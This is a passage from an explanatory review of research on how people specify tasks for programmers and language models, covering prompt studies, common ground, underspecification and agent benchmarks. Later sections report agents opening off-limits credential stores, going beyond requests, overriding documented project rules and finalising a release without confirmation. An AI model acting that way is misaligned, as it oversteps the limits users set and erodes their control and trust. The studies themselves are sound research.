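Many students thought their problem was vocabulary. To test this, Lucchetti and colleagues replaced technical terms in 953 prompts and ran the new versions on two newer models, from 2024. Replacing students' unusual words with standard terms produced no reliable improvement. Replacing standard terms with other words sometimes did harm, as when "list" became "set", which means something different to a programmer. Students who got stuck in a loop, getting the same wrong output again, eventually succeeded only 30% of the time, compared with 72% for the others. Their prompts usually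 lacked a necessary fact, and three-quarters of their edits within these loops added no new facts.

### Who writes better descriptions

The senders' own understanding was one of the best predictors of success. In the first study, each additional test case that a sender answered correctly was associated with 0.31 more correct answers from the receiver, with other factors held constant. That amounts to a difference of about 1.2 of the receiver's four test cases between a sender who got everything right and one who got everything wrong. In the second study, the association with GPT-4's direct answers was slightly stronger, at 0.37.

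Programming experience also helped, but not much. Slightly more than half of the people in the first study said they had programmed, but only 72 of the 242 met the researchers' standard, which was based mainly on a short quiz. As senders, programmers got 0.45 more of the four test cases right, and their receivers got 0.43 more right. The second figure is adjusted for the sender's score, so programmers seem to have written better descriptions than non-programmers who understood the task about equally well. The receiver's programming experience made a smaller difference (0.25), which could be due to chance.

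In the second study, GPT-4 got on average 0.38 more of its four direct answers right when the sender had programming experience. Programmers were more likely to use words such as "otherwise" and "output", while non-programmers tended to use vaguer ones such as "determine".

Experience may still matter with newer tools. In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 people who build software by prompting. Professional developers reported giving the AI more context than less experienced users did.

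### Building apps by prompt alone

Programmers might do better with AI tools because they can read and correct the code. Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) removed this advantage in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* by hiding the code. Vibe coding is building software by prompting and testing the result without looking at the code. They recruited 100 students in Zurich who had all completed an introductory computer science course, used language models for programming and had advanced English.

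The students tried out small working web apps and then wrote prompts to Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, to reproduce them or add features. They saw no written specification to copy. Two tasks had realistic purposes, such as planning meals. The third used an app whose labels gave no hint of a purpose, so students couldn't name a familiar kind of program and let the model supply the rest. A grader scored how well each finished app worked, and students earned 45% of the available points on average.

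Each student also took a 12-question computer science test and a short reasoning test, and wrote an essay explaining a technical idea to a non-expert. The correlation with the app scores was 0.39 for computer science and 0.29 for writing (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). Together, the two skills accounted for 21% of the variation in the app scores. Of those 21 percentage points, 12.5 were unique to computer science and 5.9 to writing.

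When Thorgeirsson and colleagues took general reasoning into account, the correlations fell to 0.28 for computer science and 0.19 for writing. The correlation for writing was no longer statistically significant, but writing may still matter, because the plausible range runs from about zero to 0.39 and includes the value for computer science.

The researchers expected writing skill to matter most for the app with the uninformative labels, but the correlation with essay grades was almost the same for that app (0.24) as for the task of adding features (0.25).

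An expert who had not seen the apps also graded the students' prompts for coherence, clarity and a suitable level of complexity. These grades correlated with the app scores at 0.48, more strongly than either test did. Clear prompts may well produce better apps. But because the expert graded each student's whole series of prompts together, the grades may also reflect messier prompts that students wrote after their apps kept breaking.

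The study makes it unlikely that programmers' advantage comes only from reading code. The students who did well in computer science may have been better at breaking an app into parts and noticing which behaviour they had to specify. This would fit Lucchetti and colleagues' finding about missing facts, but nobody counted the missing facts in the Zurich prompts. The study also can't show that lessons in computer science or writing would improve prompts.

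### What examples added

An example can settle a question that the sender never thought of. In the exact-change task, "five $1 bills, four $5 bills, fare $10: T" rules out both misreadings in the table.

In the first study, senders who saw examples with the story got, on average, 0.60 more of the four test cases right than those who didn't. Their receivers got 0.25 more right, a difference that could be due to chance. Seeing examples clearly helped senders understand the task, but it is less clear that the examples they wrote themselves helped receivers. A third of the senders told to write examples did not. Of the 103 descriptions from this group that did include examples, only 42 had all of them correct.

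The second study separates these effects better, because every sender saw examples but only some had to write them. Writing examples made no difference when GPT-4 answered directly. When GPT-4 wrote code, it got an average of 0.42 more test cases right, out of four, if the sender had written examples.

When GPT-4 answered directly, it gave 0.93 fewer correct answers if all of a sender's examples were wrong than if all were right. A model may follow a wrong example even when the rest of the description is right. But a sender who writes only wrong examples has probably misunderstood the task, and the comparison doesn't control for that. Senders' understanding may also explain why receivers in the first study got 0.75 fewer test cases right when the sender had reused an example from the researchers. Those examples were presumably correct, so scores were more likely lower because senders who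 were unsure of the task copied them.

### Why questions helped so little

Receivers who could ask questions got, on average, 0.06 more of the four test cases right than those who couldn't. That difference is well within chance, though Pickering and colleagues had expected that being able to ask would help. Among the receivers who could ask, those who did got an average of 0.47 fewer right than those who didn't.

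The second comparison doesn't show that questions do harm, because receivers chose whether to ask, and a receiver with a clear description has little reason to. The descriptions that led to questions were therefore probably worse to begin with, and a question could have improved one without making it as good as the others.

The first comparison avoids this problem because the researchers decided which pairs could ask questions. But receivers asked about only 27% of the descriptions. If each exchange had raised the receiver's score by half a test case, the average would have risen by about 0.13 test cases. That is no larger than the standard error of the estimate, so the study was too small to show whether questions help when people ask them.

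It does show which questions got useful replies. Questions about inputs and outputs, such as what to report in an unusual case, led to a useful exchange 62% of the time, compared with 48% for questions about what a quantity in the description meant. Other receivers asked about irrelevant parts of the story or said only that they didn't understand, which gave the sender little to work with.

GPT-4 gave feedback much more often in the second study, on 81% of the descriptions, partly because its instructions told it to check that the text covered every possible case, "even tricky test contexts". It raised an average of 2.2 points each time, but not all of them were sensible. For example, it asked one sender, "Does the client need to pay for the free smoothie?" Feedback was associated with 0.20 more correct answers out of four when GPT-4 answered directly, just short of statistical significance,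 and with almost no difference when it wrote code.

Non-programmers needed the feedback more but responded to it for only 71 of 101 descriptions, while programmers responded for 44 of 45. When they responded, both groups improved the description about four times in five. Each valid criticism from GPT-4 was associated with 0.31 fewer correct direct answers, presumably because the description had a real flaw, and each useful reply was associated with 0.31 more.

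## How the supposed reader changes the description

Some of the senders who left out necessary information had not understood the task. Others may have understood it but thought the receiver already knew the missing part or could work it out. People often make such assumptions and are usually right, as when they ask a neighbour to feed the cat without explaining how to open a tin.

The psychologist Herbert Clark studied the information that two people share and know they share, which he called their common ground. Some of it comes from things they have done together, and some from belonging to the same group. Two nurses who have never met can each assume the other knows how to read a drug chart.

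The philosopher Paul Grice proposed in 1975 that speakers follow a maxim of quantity, giving as much information as the conversation requires and no more. Saying too much can mislead, because listeners look for a reason to mention the obvious. If a host tells a guest to use the front door, the guest may wonder whether something is wrong with the back door.

### Too little and too much

Together, these two ideas predict what happens when a sender has the wrong picture of the receiver. Let N be the facts that the receiver needs, K the facts that the receiver already has or can work out, and B the facts that the sender believes the receiver has or can work out. A sender who follows the maxim writes down only the facts that are in N but not in B. The errors are then:

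missing facts = those in N and B, but not in K

unnecessary facts = those in N and K, but not in B

Suppose a manager wants her assistant to send the monthly sales report to the board, as a PDF, by noon on Friday. She thinks he knows everything except the deadline, so she writes "Please send the report by noon on Friday". But he is off sick, and his replacement knows only that the office sends its reports as PDFs. The message doesn't tell the replacement which report to send or who should get it. If the manager had been writing for a stranger, she would have included all four facts, and the replacement would have needed all of them except the format.

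The same description can include unnecessary explanation and still leave out necessary information. Someone who thinks of a language model as slow to understand but familiar with their office may explain how to calculate an average and forget to say which year's figures to use.

A missing fact is usually worse than an unnecessary one, but extra detail takes time to write. Yang, Shi and colleagues also found that models met the stated requirements less reliably when a prompt contained more of them.

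The prediction assumes that senders know what is in N. Someone who has never considered how to count repeated numbers can't explain it, however well they know the reader.

### Writing for a reader of limited intelligence

Miller asked his students to write for other people, so he couldn't tell whether they left out "otherwise" because they hadn't thought of it or because a clerk wouldn't need it. In *What Non-Programmers Know about Programming*, Galotti and Ganong (1985) made sure writers understood how limited the reader's intelligence was. According to Pane and colleagues' summary, this made the instructions more precise.

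So Miller's students could probably have been more precise too. A clerk would very likely go to the right file without being told, and the students may have left some of the missing steps Miller counted to the clerk's common sense. Greater precision doesn't make instructions sufficient, though, and a warning about the reader can't help with steps the writer never worked out.

The warning is also harder to apply to a current language model, because people can't tell from "limited intelligence" where the limits are. A model can write the loop that Miller's students left out, but it can't account for an office never holding meetings late on Fridays unless somebody mentions this or gives it access to the calendar.

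### A new colleague and an AI system

In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 16 people each write about one project for both kinds of reader. The participants were software engineers, researchers and designers from the same institution, with extensive experience using AI tools that work for long periods. Each participant chose a project, such as planning a home renovation or building a musical instrument controlled by gestures, and imagined managing a team whose new member would spend a few months on it.

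Each participant had 20 minutes to write a specification for a human colleague and 20 minutes to write one for an AI system, in varying order. The researchers described the system as competent, able to search the internet and run code, and built on the best models then available, such as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7.

The specifications for the AI system averaged 346 words, and those for the colleague 175. Both typically explained why the project mattered and what it should achieve. In the AI versions, all 16 participants also prescribed the output in detail, for instance with templates or lists of documents to produce. Half told the system where to look for information, and many told it when to stop and report.

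The man planning the renovation gave the AI system a long list of sources, including the city's planning department and social media posts by people with first-hand experience. He said that for a human he would keep only the first two paragraphs, because he shouldn't hire anyone who didn't know to go to the planning department. The person he hired would be a stranger, but he assumes common ground because of the hiring process, much as a nurse would with another nurse.

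The AI system almost certainly had information about planning departments too, but participants doubted whether it would use the right knowledge at the right time. One engineer worried that if he told it only to "use a database", it would choose Postgres, which is powerful but would be very hard to maintain. He expected a colleague to see that the project needed something simpler. So K must contain only facts that the receiver will apply, which is harder for a sender to judge than what the receiver has read.

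Participants also spelled out freedoms they took for granted with people. One told the AI system to report every day and otherwise to "explore as broadly and widely as you see fit". None of the specifications for colleagues gave such permission.

Participants may have written more for the AI system partly because they weren't worried about overloading it, so the extra length doesn't show that they thought it needed twice as much information. One participant said she wouldn't give a colleague 5,000 files at once, while another assumed that an AI system could take in a whole collection of documents without being "overwhelmed or insulted". On the other hand, the colleague's version often included phrases to make the project attractive, such as "would you be interested in", so the difference in actual instructions could be even larger than the word counts suggest.

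The design may also have exaggerated the contrast. Each person wrote both versions within an hour, and someone writing the same thing for two readers will naturally look for ways to make the versions differ. These early adopters also worked for a large technology company, where they rarely saw what computation cost, and they may have had firmer ideas than most people about how AI systems go wrong.

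The most important limitation is that nobody carried out either version. Participants felt both were complete, but Miller's students had also thought their problems hardly needed explaining. The longer specifications might have worked better, or they might have made the AI system follow a worse plan than it would have chosen itself.

Petridis and colleagues expect people to need less step-by-step instruction as models get better at inferring what they want. People's demands for regular reports may stay useful for longer. One participant feared that the system would "steamroll right ahead", which is close to the unrequested actions that OpenAI later reported in GPT-5.6.

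### When the reader answers back

People can also build common ground as they talk, because a question or a wrong answer shows the speaker what to add. This happened in *Beyond Prompts*, the 2024 comparison of GPT-4 with human assistants, where users had up to 15 minutes with each. The researchers chose tasks that participants had said would motivate them. Two pairs worked on a fairly simple task, such as choosing a gift, and two on a more complex one, such as learning web development.

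Users explained to the human assistant what was wrong with a suggestion, corrected misunderstandings and volunteered background information. With GPT-4, which often produced long lists, they tended to skip the suggestions they disliked and continue with the ones they liked.

Skipping a suggestion saves the user effort, but it doesn't tell the model why the suggestion was wrong. If someone skips a scented candle without explaining that their sister has asthma, the next list may well include perfume. The human assistants picked a few of GPT-4's suggestions and presented them gradually, which let users react to each one.

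Users' beliefs about the reader may not be the only reason for these differences. They could speak to the assistant but had to type to GPT-4, and interrupting or adding a quick remark is much easier in speech. The assistants also asked more questions. With only four users and no measure of whether anyone got a better gift, the study can't separate these explanations.

People can struggle to state their requests clearly even when the reader is human. Pickering and colleagues cite work by Drosos and colleagues in which researchers acted as go-betweens for participants, who sometimes had this difficulty even though they were mostly skilled and highly educated.

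### Politeness and the search for a syntax

Some people write to a model much as they would to a person, even when this works badly. For *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues followed ten people who tried to build a tutorial chatbot on GPT-3 by writing instructions in English. Four were professional programmers, three were amateurs, and three had little or no programming experience.

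In an interview for AI2050's *Community Perspective*, co-author Qian Yang describes people's reluctance to repeat an instruction. The researchers had told them that writing "be succinct" three times makes a short answer more likely, but people felt that repeating it was "impolite". The maxim of quantity explains why, since saying the same thing three times to another person implies that they weren't paying attention.

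Other users worry that a model needs exact wording, as a programming language does. In *Discovering the Syntax and Strategies of Natural Language Programming* (Jiang, Toh and colleagues, 2022), participants worked on two programming tasks with GenLine, a tool that used a language model to turn English requests into code. They felt that they needed to learn the model's "syntax", even though they could type ordinary English.

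The belief that wording matters may have been reasonable in 2022, when small changes could make a large difference to the output. But it wastes people's effort if they keep rewording a request that lacks a necessary fact. Lucchetti and colleagues saw students do this in 2024 and concluded that the students didn't understand how much information a model needs.

With the models of late 2026, people who are reluctant to repeat an instruction probably lose almost nothing, because one clear statement is normally enough. Politeness adds a few words and does little harm. Looking for a secret syntax still wastes time that would be better spent checking whether the request is complete.

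A more serious problem is that participants in the 2023 study tended to "over-generalize", in Pickering and colleagues' words, and to try out prompts opportunistically instead of testing them systematically. Yang gives the example of someone who decides that ChatGPT can give medical advice because its answers to three questions sounded correct. This inference often works with people, because a colleague who has handled three requests properly has probably understood the job and will ask if the fourth is strange. But a prompt can work for three inputs and fail on the fourth without any sign of trouble. Someone who needs a single answer may never notice this, but if a developer's chatbot serves thousands of people, some of them will.

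### Using descriptions for people as evidence about prompts

Angert and colleagues asked participants to write to an artist, and LARC's describers wrote for another participant. These descriptions are evidence about prompting only to the extent that people write the same way for a person and a model.

*Compass vs Railway Tracks* suggests that people who address an AI system may give more instructions. The difference is probably smaller for a drawing of some rings than for a months-long project, which leaves far more to a colleague's judgement. Angert's participants also had only one message and had to be as descriptive as possible, so they had less reason to rely on the artist's common sense.

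People who leave something out because they misunderstood the target will leave it out for any reader, but those who leave it out because a person would know it anyway may include it for a machine. The same uncertainty applies to the framing and validation phrases in LARC. People who expect a machine to follow their text exactly might leave out the framing. But they might write more validation phrases, since participants in *Compass vs Railway Tracks* often gave the AI system explicit criteria for judging its work.

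Pickering and colleagues changed both the reader and the tasks between their two studies, so we can't tell from them how much the reader matters. The models' scores on descriptions from the first study show how well models could use text written for people, but not what the same senders would have written to a model.

A better test would tell half the participants, chosen at random, that an artist will read their description and the other half that an image model will, and keep everything else the same. The researchers could compare the two sets of descriptions to see whether people write differently for each reader, then give every description to both artists and image models to see whether the difference helps the intended reader.

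The results would still become outdated, because people's beliefs about AI change along with the models. Someone writing a prompt in 2022 may never have used a language model before, while many people now use one every day and have learned what they can leave out. Descriptions written for a human artist are less direct evidence about prompting, but they should stay relevant longer, since people's expectations of artists have changed much less.

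## Ways a description falls short of the intention, and what each costs

Pickering and colleagues found that most of the descriptions they audited lacked something the receiver needed. Their count doesn't show who could have supplied it. Often the sender knows the missing part and would give it if asked. But it may be in a document the sender has never read, or the sender may not have decided yet.

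### One request, five gaps

*Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) gives "Write a toast for Taylor" as an example of a prompt that is too vague. Suppose somebody types it to an AI assistant that can read their email. Each row of the table shows one thing going wrong.

| What goes wrong | In the toast | Who has the missing information | Would asking the user help? |
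|---|---|---|---|
| The words allow two readings | The user wants a speech for Taylor to give, and the assistant writes one in Taylor's honour | The user | Yes, one short question is enough |
| Needed information is missing | The user doesn't mention that Taylor is retiring | The user, and perhaps an invitation in their email | Yes, but the assistant may be able to look it up |
| The user has a preference they didn't voice | The user can't stand speeches that rhyme | The user | Yes, if the assistant thinks of asking about rhyme |
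| The user hasn't formed the preference yet | The user finds out that they want a funny toast only when they read one | Nobody | Not with a direct question |
| The user is wrong about what the task requires | The user asks for five minutes, but the organiser has given each speaker two | The organiser | Not with an open question, because the user would say "five minutes" |

The second and third rows both show underspecification, but they differ in where an assistant could find the missing information. Anyone giving this toast needs to know that Taylor is retiring, so that fact is probably written down somewhere. A dislike of rhyme is one person's preference and may never have come up before.

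Questions help least in the fourth row. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a poem about an animal. A draft about a dog makes them realise that they want a pet. A cat would suit them better, but they haven't thought of cats, so they can't answer the question "what type of pet?". A draft about a cat would show them what they want. The user's intention includes anything they would accept on sight, so a description can fall short of it even when the user could not have written a better one.

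People can be wrong about the system or about the situation, and asking them questions works better for the first kind of mistake. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, imagine a customer who tells a bank's chatbot to pay the rent. The customer expects it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month, but it pays at once from the current account, which leads to overdraft fees. Asking how the customer expects the payment to happen would reveal this mistake about the system. The user with the five-minute toast is wrong about the party, so the assistant has to find the organiser's schedule before it can ask whether to shorten the speech.

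Sikes and Sreedharan tested language models on planning puzzles in which a simulated user had hidden goals and false beliefs about the starting situation. No model asked a question unless its prompt told it to. Without asking questions, Qwen3.5-27B, which generally did best, found all the hidden goals in 15% to 56% of puzzles, depending on the type. Asking questions greatly improved results for some types of puzzle, but not all.

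### How researchers divide up the problem

*How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) separates preferences that users have not fully formed, details they have left open, and decisions they have made but not communicated. It points out that features that look alike on screen can address different problems. If an assistant asks "Funny or serious?", one user reports a decision already made, while another decides on the spot. Current systems almost never record which happened, so they treat "funny, I suppose" as a firm requirement.

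Subramonyam and colleagues start from what the user doesn't know. An older and influential account of how people use software, by Donald Norman, runs from having a goal through forming an intention to carrying out actions and judging the result. Designers mostly took the intention for granted, because somebody who clicks "Bold" has already decided what to do. With a language model, forming the intention is most of the user's work. The distance between a person's first intention and a prompt that would get a good result is what Subramonyam and colleagues call the gulf of envisioning. It has three parts:

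- not knowing what the task should be, given what the model can do (the capability gap)
- not knowing how to instruct the model (the instruction gap)
- not knowing what output to expect (the intentionality gap)

Someone who wants a toast written may not know that the assistant could find anecdotes in old emails, how to ask for warmth without sentimentality, or what "humorous" will produce. Each of these gaps in knowledge can lead to an incomplete prompt, so each can apply to more than one row of the table. People who can't predict what a model does by default can't tell which preferences they need to state. The account is theoretical and includes no estimate of how often each gap occurs.

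Researchers also disagree about what "underspecified" means. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call a request ambiguous if it is unclear which problem the user means, and underspecified if the problem is clear but facts about the case are missing. For example, a patient's request is underspecified if it asks what to do about pelvic pain without saying how long the pain has lasted.

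*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) distinguishes ambiguity from underspecification differently. It treats ambiguity as a property of language, and calls an instruction underspecified when the words and context together don't settle which actions the user wants. In the paper's example, a user tells an agent (a system that can take actions as well as write text) to "handle" a request, and the agent pays overdue tickets. The user might have wanted to reject the request or just to hear about it. The paper calls this instruction underspecified, but by the other definition it is ambiguous, because the doubt is about what the user wants.

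In the toast example, if an email makes clear that Taylor is giving the speech, the wording still has two readings, but She and colleagues would no longer count the request as underspecified. Other papers use "underspecified" for both ambiguous and incomplete requests, so one paper's failure rate may include cases that another leaves out.

### Requirements the user never knew about

An online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks a coding agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". According to the shop's logs, most of the payments that timed out had gone through and only the confirmation was lost, so a simple retry will charge those customers twice.

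*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to distinguish three sets of requirements. The stated requirements are what the owner asked for, here a retry. The true requirements are what the job needs, including that each customer pays only once. The inferred requirements are the agent's estimate of the true ones, based on the instruction and whatever it can inspect.

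The owner would certainly agree that nobody should pay twice, but has no reason to mention it, so an agent that asks whether there is anything else it should know will probably learn nothing. If the agent has read the logs, it can ask a precise question or check whether the first payment went through before it tries again.

Gaps like this seem to be common. In 100 logged conversations with coding agents, Liu and colleagues found that 56% of the first instructions left out requirements that turned out to be necessary. Users later added useful requirements, and the agent could have inferred 52% of them from the project itself.

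One study tested how well agents discover unstated requirements, using 64 software and research tasks. Each task had five requirements that an agent could discover from the code, the records or test runs. A simulated user gave an instruction that covered at most two of the five, and in 39% of the tasks it covered none. Eight leading models finished 61% to 83% of the tasks with complete instructions, but only 3% to 28% at the first attempt with incomplete ones. Each model's success rate fell by 53 to 67 percentage points.

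Part of this drop comes from the study's design. Many real instructions leave out less than the study's did, and an agent that missed any one of the five requirements failed the whole task. The share of requirements that the models met still fell a lot, by 23 to 43 percentage points.

Complaints from the user helped only partly. After each failure, the simulated user described a consequence, such as an order charged twice, and the model could try again up to three times. The eight models fixed 45% of the reported problems on the next attempt and another 15% on the one after that, leaving 40% unfixed after both. Most often, they fixed the reported case but missed the rule behind it.

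Agents recovered less in research tasks than in software tasks. A test run will often show that a program breaks an unstated requirement, but a study with the wrong control group can run to completion with no sign of the mistake.

### Unfinished work and broken rules

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, compared the damage done by different gaps in instructions. They wrote one complete and six weaker versions of the instructions for each of 48 tasks. In each weaker version, either the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. The goal is the result the user wants, and the context is the information needed to produce it, such as which file to use. The constraints are limits on what the agent may do along the way.

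Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), for a total of 20,160 runs. A run counted as complete if the agent did the job, as compliant if it kept to the constraints, and as a success if it did both.

| Instructions | Complete | Compliant | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
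| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions, unclear goals cut completion by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points but compliance by 73.0. Unclear context also left most tasks unfinished, and agents used the most computation on these tasks, probably because they had to find and compare possible sources.

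The 57.2 points overstate how badly the agents handled unclear goals. In some of the unfinished runs, the agent stopped to ask what the user wanted. This was often the right thing to do, but the experiment provided no answers to the agents' questions.

An unstated constraint causes a failure that is harder to notice than one caused by an unclear goal. An unclear goal usually leaves the user with no result or the wrong one, which they can see, but an agent can break an unstated constraint and still deliver what the user asked for. In one task, the agent has to set the access permissions for a directory. It can set them correctly and still break a constraint by opening a store of credentials that was off limits. The finished permissions look the same either way, so the user would have to read the log of the agent's actions and check it against a rule they hadn't thought to write down.

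The bottom row of the table shows how rarely the agents kept to a sensible limit without being told to, so it doesn't measure disobedience. The test may seem unfair, and Huang, Li and colleagues also made it difficult by adding tools that reached protected information. In one of the ambiguous versions, the descriptions of these tools made them look approved. But real computers also contain passwords and private files, and OpenAI has warned that GPT-5.6, two versions of which were among the five models tested, may assume it can do whatever the user hasn't prohibited.

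### Good citations for the wrong question

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, first looked at what people leave out when they use a research agent, which searches for sources and writes a long report with citations. Three junior researchers used such an agent for two weeks. In 176 conversations, the last version of their question included something the first lacked. They added the scope of the question in 45% of these conversations, a technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%.

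The logs can't show which of these details the researchers had in mind from the start, and the agent could have learned only those by asking.

Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three public benchmarks. In one question, "NSAIDs" (a class of anti-inflammatory drugs) became "pain relievers", a term that also covers paracetamol. Three agents answered the original and altered questions, and an AI judge scored every answer against what the original question required.

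Leaving out the scope or a technical term lowered scores significantly for most agents and benchmarks. Leaving out a preference usually did less harm. The share of citations that supported their claims did not change significantly, so checking the citations would not reveal that a report on pain relievers covers the wrong drugs.

The three agents mostly failed to recognise that anything was missing from the question, and each most often answered as if it were complete. When an agent did notice a gap, it usually stated an assumption and carried on. Two of the agents used fairly small models and the third used GPT-5.4, so the strongest systems of late 2026 may do better.

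Models are better at noticing gaps when told to look for them. Huang, Zhang and colleagues gave models logic problems and asked how many facts were missing. The models wrongly answered that nothing was missing in only 0.6% of the problems. But they guessed too low more often than too high, by about four to one when two facts were missing. Knowing which facts to ask for was harder still. When the models had to work out the number themselves, none chose the right two facts in more than 40% of the problems.

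### When ten answers agree

A system can check a request for ambiguity by running it several times. If a model writes ten programs for the same request and they behave differently, the request probably allows more than one reading, and the system can ask the user about the difference. Several published methods work this way. However, all ten programs can agree even when the request is unclear, as Richter and Papadakis (2026) show in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*.

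Richter and Papadakis took 378 short programming tasks, in versions that other researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, and gave them to three models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. All ten programs a model wrote for a task behaved alike for between 50.3% and 73.0% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of flaw. Richter and Papadakis call this semantic collapse, because the possible meanings of the request collapse into one.

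Collapse is harmless if the model settles on the meaning the user intended, but harmful if every program is wrong in the same way, which happened in 23% to 55% of the flawed tasks and about a tenth of the original ones. One original task asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. The task's author wanted the largest whole number, but the models' programs consistently returned the largest number of any kind. Given a list containing 4, 9.5 and "pear", they would return 9.5 instead of 4.

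When ten programs match, R (the set of possible outputs) is probably small, but it may still include outputs outside A (the set of acceptable ones).

They are not even strong evidence that R is small. If the model produces a second reading with probability p each time, the chance that ten samples all miss it is:

(1 − p)¹⁰

If a second reading of the request would turn up in 10% of samples, there is a 35% chance that ten samples will all miss it. Ten matching programs rule out, with 95% confidence, only a second reading that would turn up more than about 26% of the time. Richter and Papadakis calculate that lowering that threshold to 1% would take about 300 samples per task. Even 300 matching samples would only show how the model interprets the request, and the user may have meant something else.

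These results also cast doubt on a claim by Huang, Zhang and colleagues, who write that ambiguity "tends to declare itself" because the request contains both readings but no sign of missing facts. That may be true for a careful human reader, but Qwen3-32B collapsed on 73.0% of the ambiguous tasks and 50.3% of the incomplete ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 differed slightly in the other direction, at 59.8% and 66.1%.

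Disagreement between samples is still useful when it appears. Richter and Papadakis simulated a system that asked the user about differences between its own programs, and GPT-4.1-mini's success rate on ambiguous tasks rose from 36.4% to 51.3%. But for 23.0% of the tasks, the system returned a wrong program without asking anything. It could also ask questions that didn't address the error, such as asking about empty lists because two wrong programs differed only in how they treated them.

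### Complaints from real coding sessions

Benchmarks show what happens when researchers remove information on purpose. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead examined 20,574 sessions of developers working with coding agents between September 2024 and April 2026. A language model identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. The categories used to classify these episodes could overlap.

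In 38.33% of the episodes, the agent broke a constraint the developer had stated, and in 26.95% it misread what the developer wanted. Only the misreadings involve a gap between description and intention. For example, a developer who asks for pagination and gets infinite scrolling instead of numbered pages could have been more precise. But if an agent keeps asking for confirmation after being told to stop, the instruction was clear, and a better prompt probably would not have helped much.

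Tang and colleagues attribute 44.10% of the misreadings to underspecified instructions. An unclear instruction was a cause in 15.36% of all episodes, while failure to follow a clear one was a cause in 36.49%. These shares are approximate, because the causes assigned by the model matched human experts' labels only 72% of the time, and about a quarter of the episodes had no cause that the model could determine.

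The lower numbers for incomplete descriptions are probably underestimates, because the logs contain only failures that a developer noticed and complained about. People easily notice when an agent breaks a rule they have just written, but they are much less likely to notice the failures in the bottom row of Huang, Li and colleagues' table, because they never thought of the rule.

In 90.50% of the episodes where the agent visibly failed, the developer spent extra effort and trusted the agent less, but the system wasn't damaged. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, and in most of these the agent had crossed an explicit limit on its authority, for example by finalising a release without confirmation. The harm stayed limited partly because people were watching. When the log recorded how a problem ended, the agent had corrected itself without a complaint only 2.99% of the time.

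### Questions that rely on a picture

People also leave things out because they expect a picture to show them. Choi, Son and colleagues collected 653 questions with images from Korean online forums for *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026). One person had taken a hook off the ceiling and asked how to remove the part that was left. The researchers had GPT-5.1 rewrite each question to state what the person had left unsaid, and human reviewers corrected the results. The rewritten hook question mentions the ceiling, the white hanger and the metal fitting.

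Rewriting the questions raised the scores of the six models compared by 8 to 22 points out of 100. GPT-5, a model from 2025, went from 48.0 to 57.6, and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano went from 21.2 to 43.0. Letting GPT-5 search the web helped less than rewriting the questions, presumably because searching for an answer requires first identifying what the question is about.

Some of this gain came from directing the models to details already in the photograph, such as the hook and the ceiling. The rewriting sometimes added knowledge too. One person asked whether a game contained more baby dragons than the three in a screenshot, and the rewritten question named the game and the character who sets the task. Choi and colleagues had removed the questions that earlier models found easy, so the scores are lower than they would be for everyday questions. But people on the forums had answered these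 questions as first written, so the original wording was often enough for at least one human reader.

### Instructions as evidence

Liu and colleagues argue that an agent should treat an instruction as evidence of what the task requires, not as a full list of requirements. People write instructions without knowing everything about the task, and some of what they don't know is in files the agent can read. An agent that relies only on the instruction will repeat the user's mistakes.

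In one test, the same models worked under two sets of orders. One set told them to treat the instruction as complete and infer nothing beyond it, and the other told them to treat it as evidence and investigate. On the first attempt, the eight leading models met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements when told to investigate. The literal orders were deliberately strict, so the gain over an ordinary agent, which infers some things anyway, would probably be smaller.

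One objection to letting an agent infer is that it will also guess wrongly and do things nobody wanted, and Liu and colleagues' own results support this. The most common fault in the 100 failed attempts they examined, found in 25 of them, was that the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own and stuck to it. In Tang and colleagues' logs, 10.20% of episodes involved an agent that went beyond the request, for instance by treating a question about some code as permission to change it. Literal systems are also more predictable. If the assistant cuts the toast to two minutes because of a schedule it found, and the schedule was for last year's party, the user will wish it had just followed the instruction.

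The objection is most convincing when an inference adds actions, but in the payment example the inference prevents a second charge. An agent that takes requests literally isn't necessarily cautious either, since a request that doesn't mention credentials doesn't forbid reading them. It therefore seems reasonable to let agents infer limits more freely than new tasks, although an agent that infers the wrong limit can leave part of the job undone.

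A system can treat an instruction as evidence and still give it great weight. In one of the logged sessions, a developer asked for a minimal change to one column of a database, and the agent expanded it into a full migration. The word "minimal" was much stronger evidence of what the developer wanted than any general idea of good practice.

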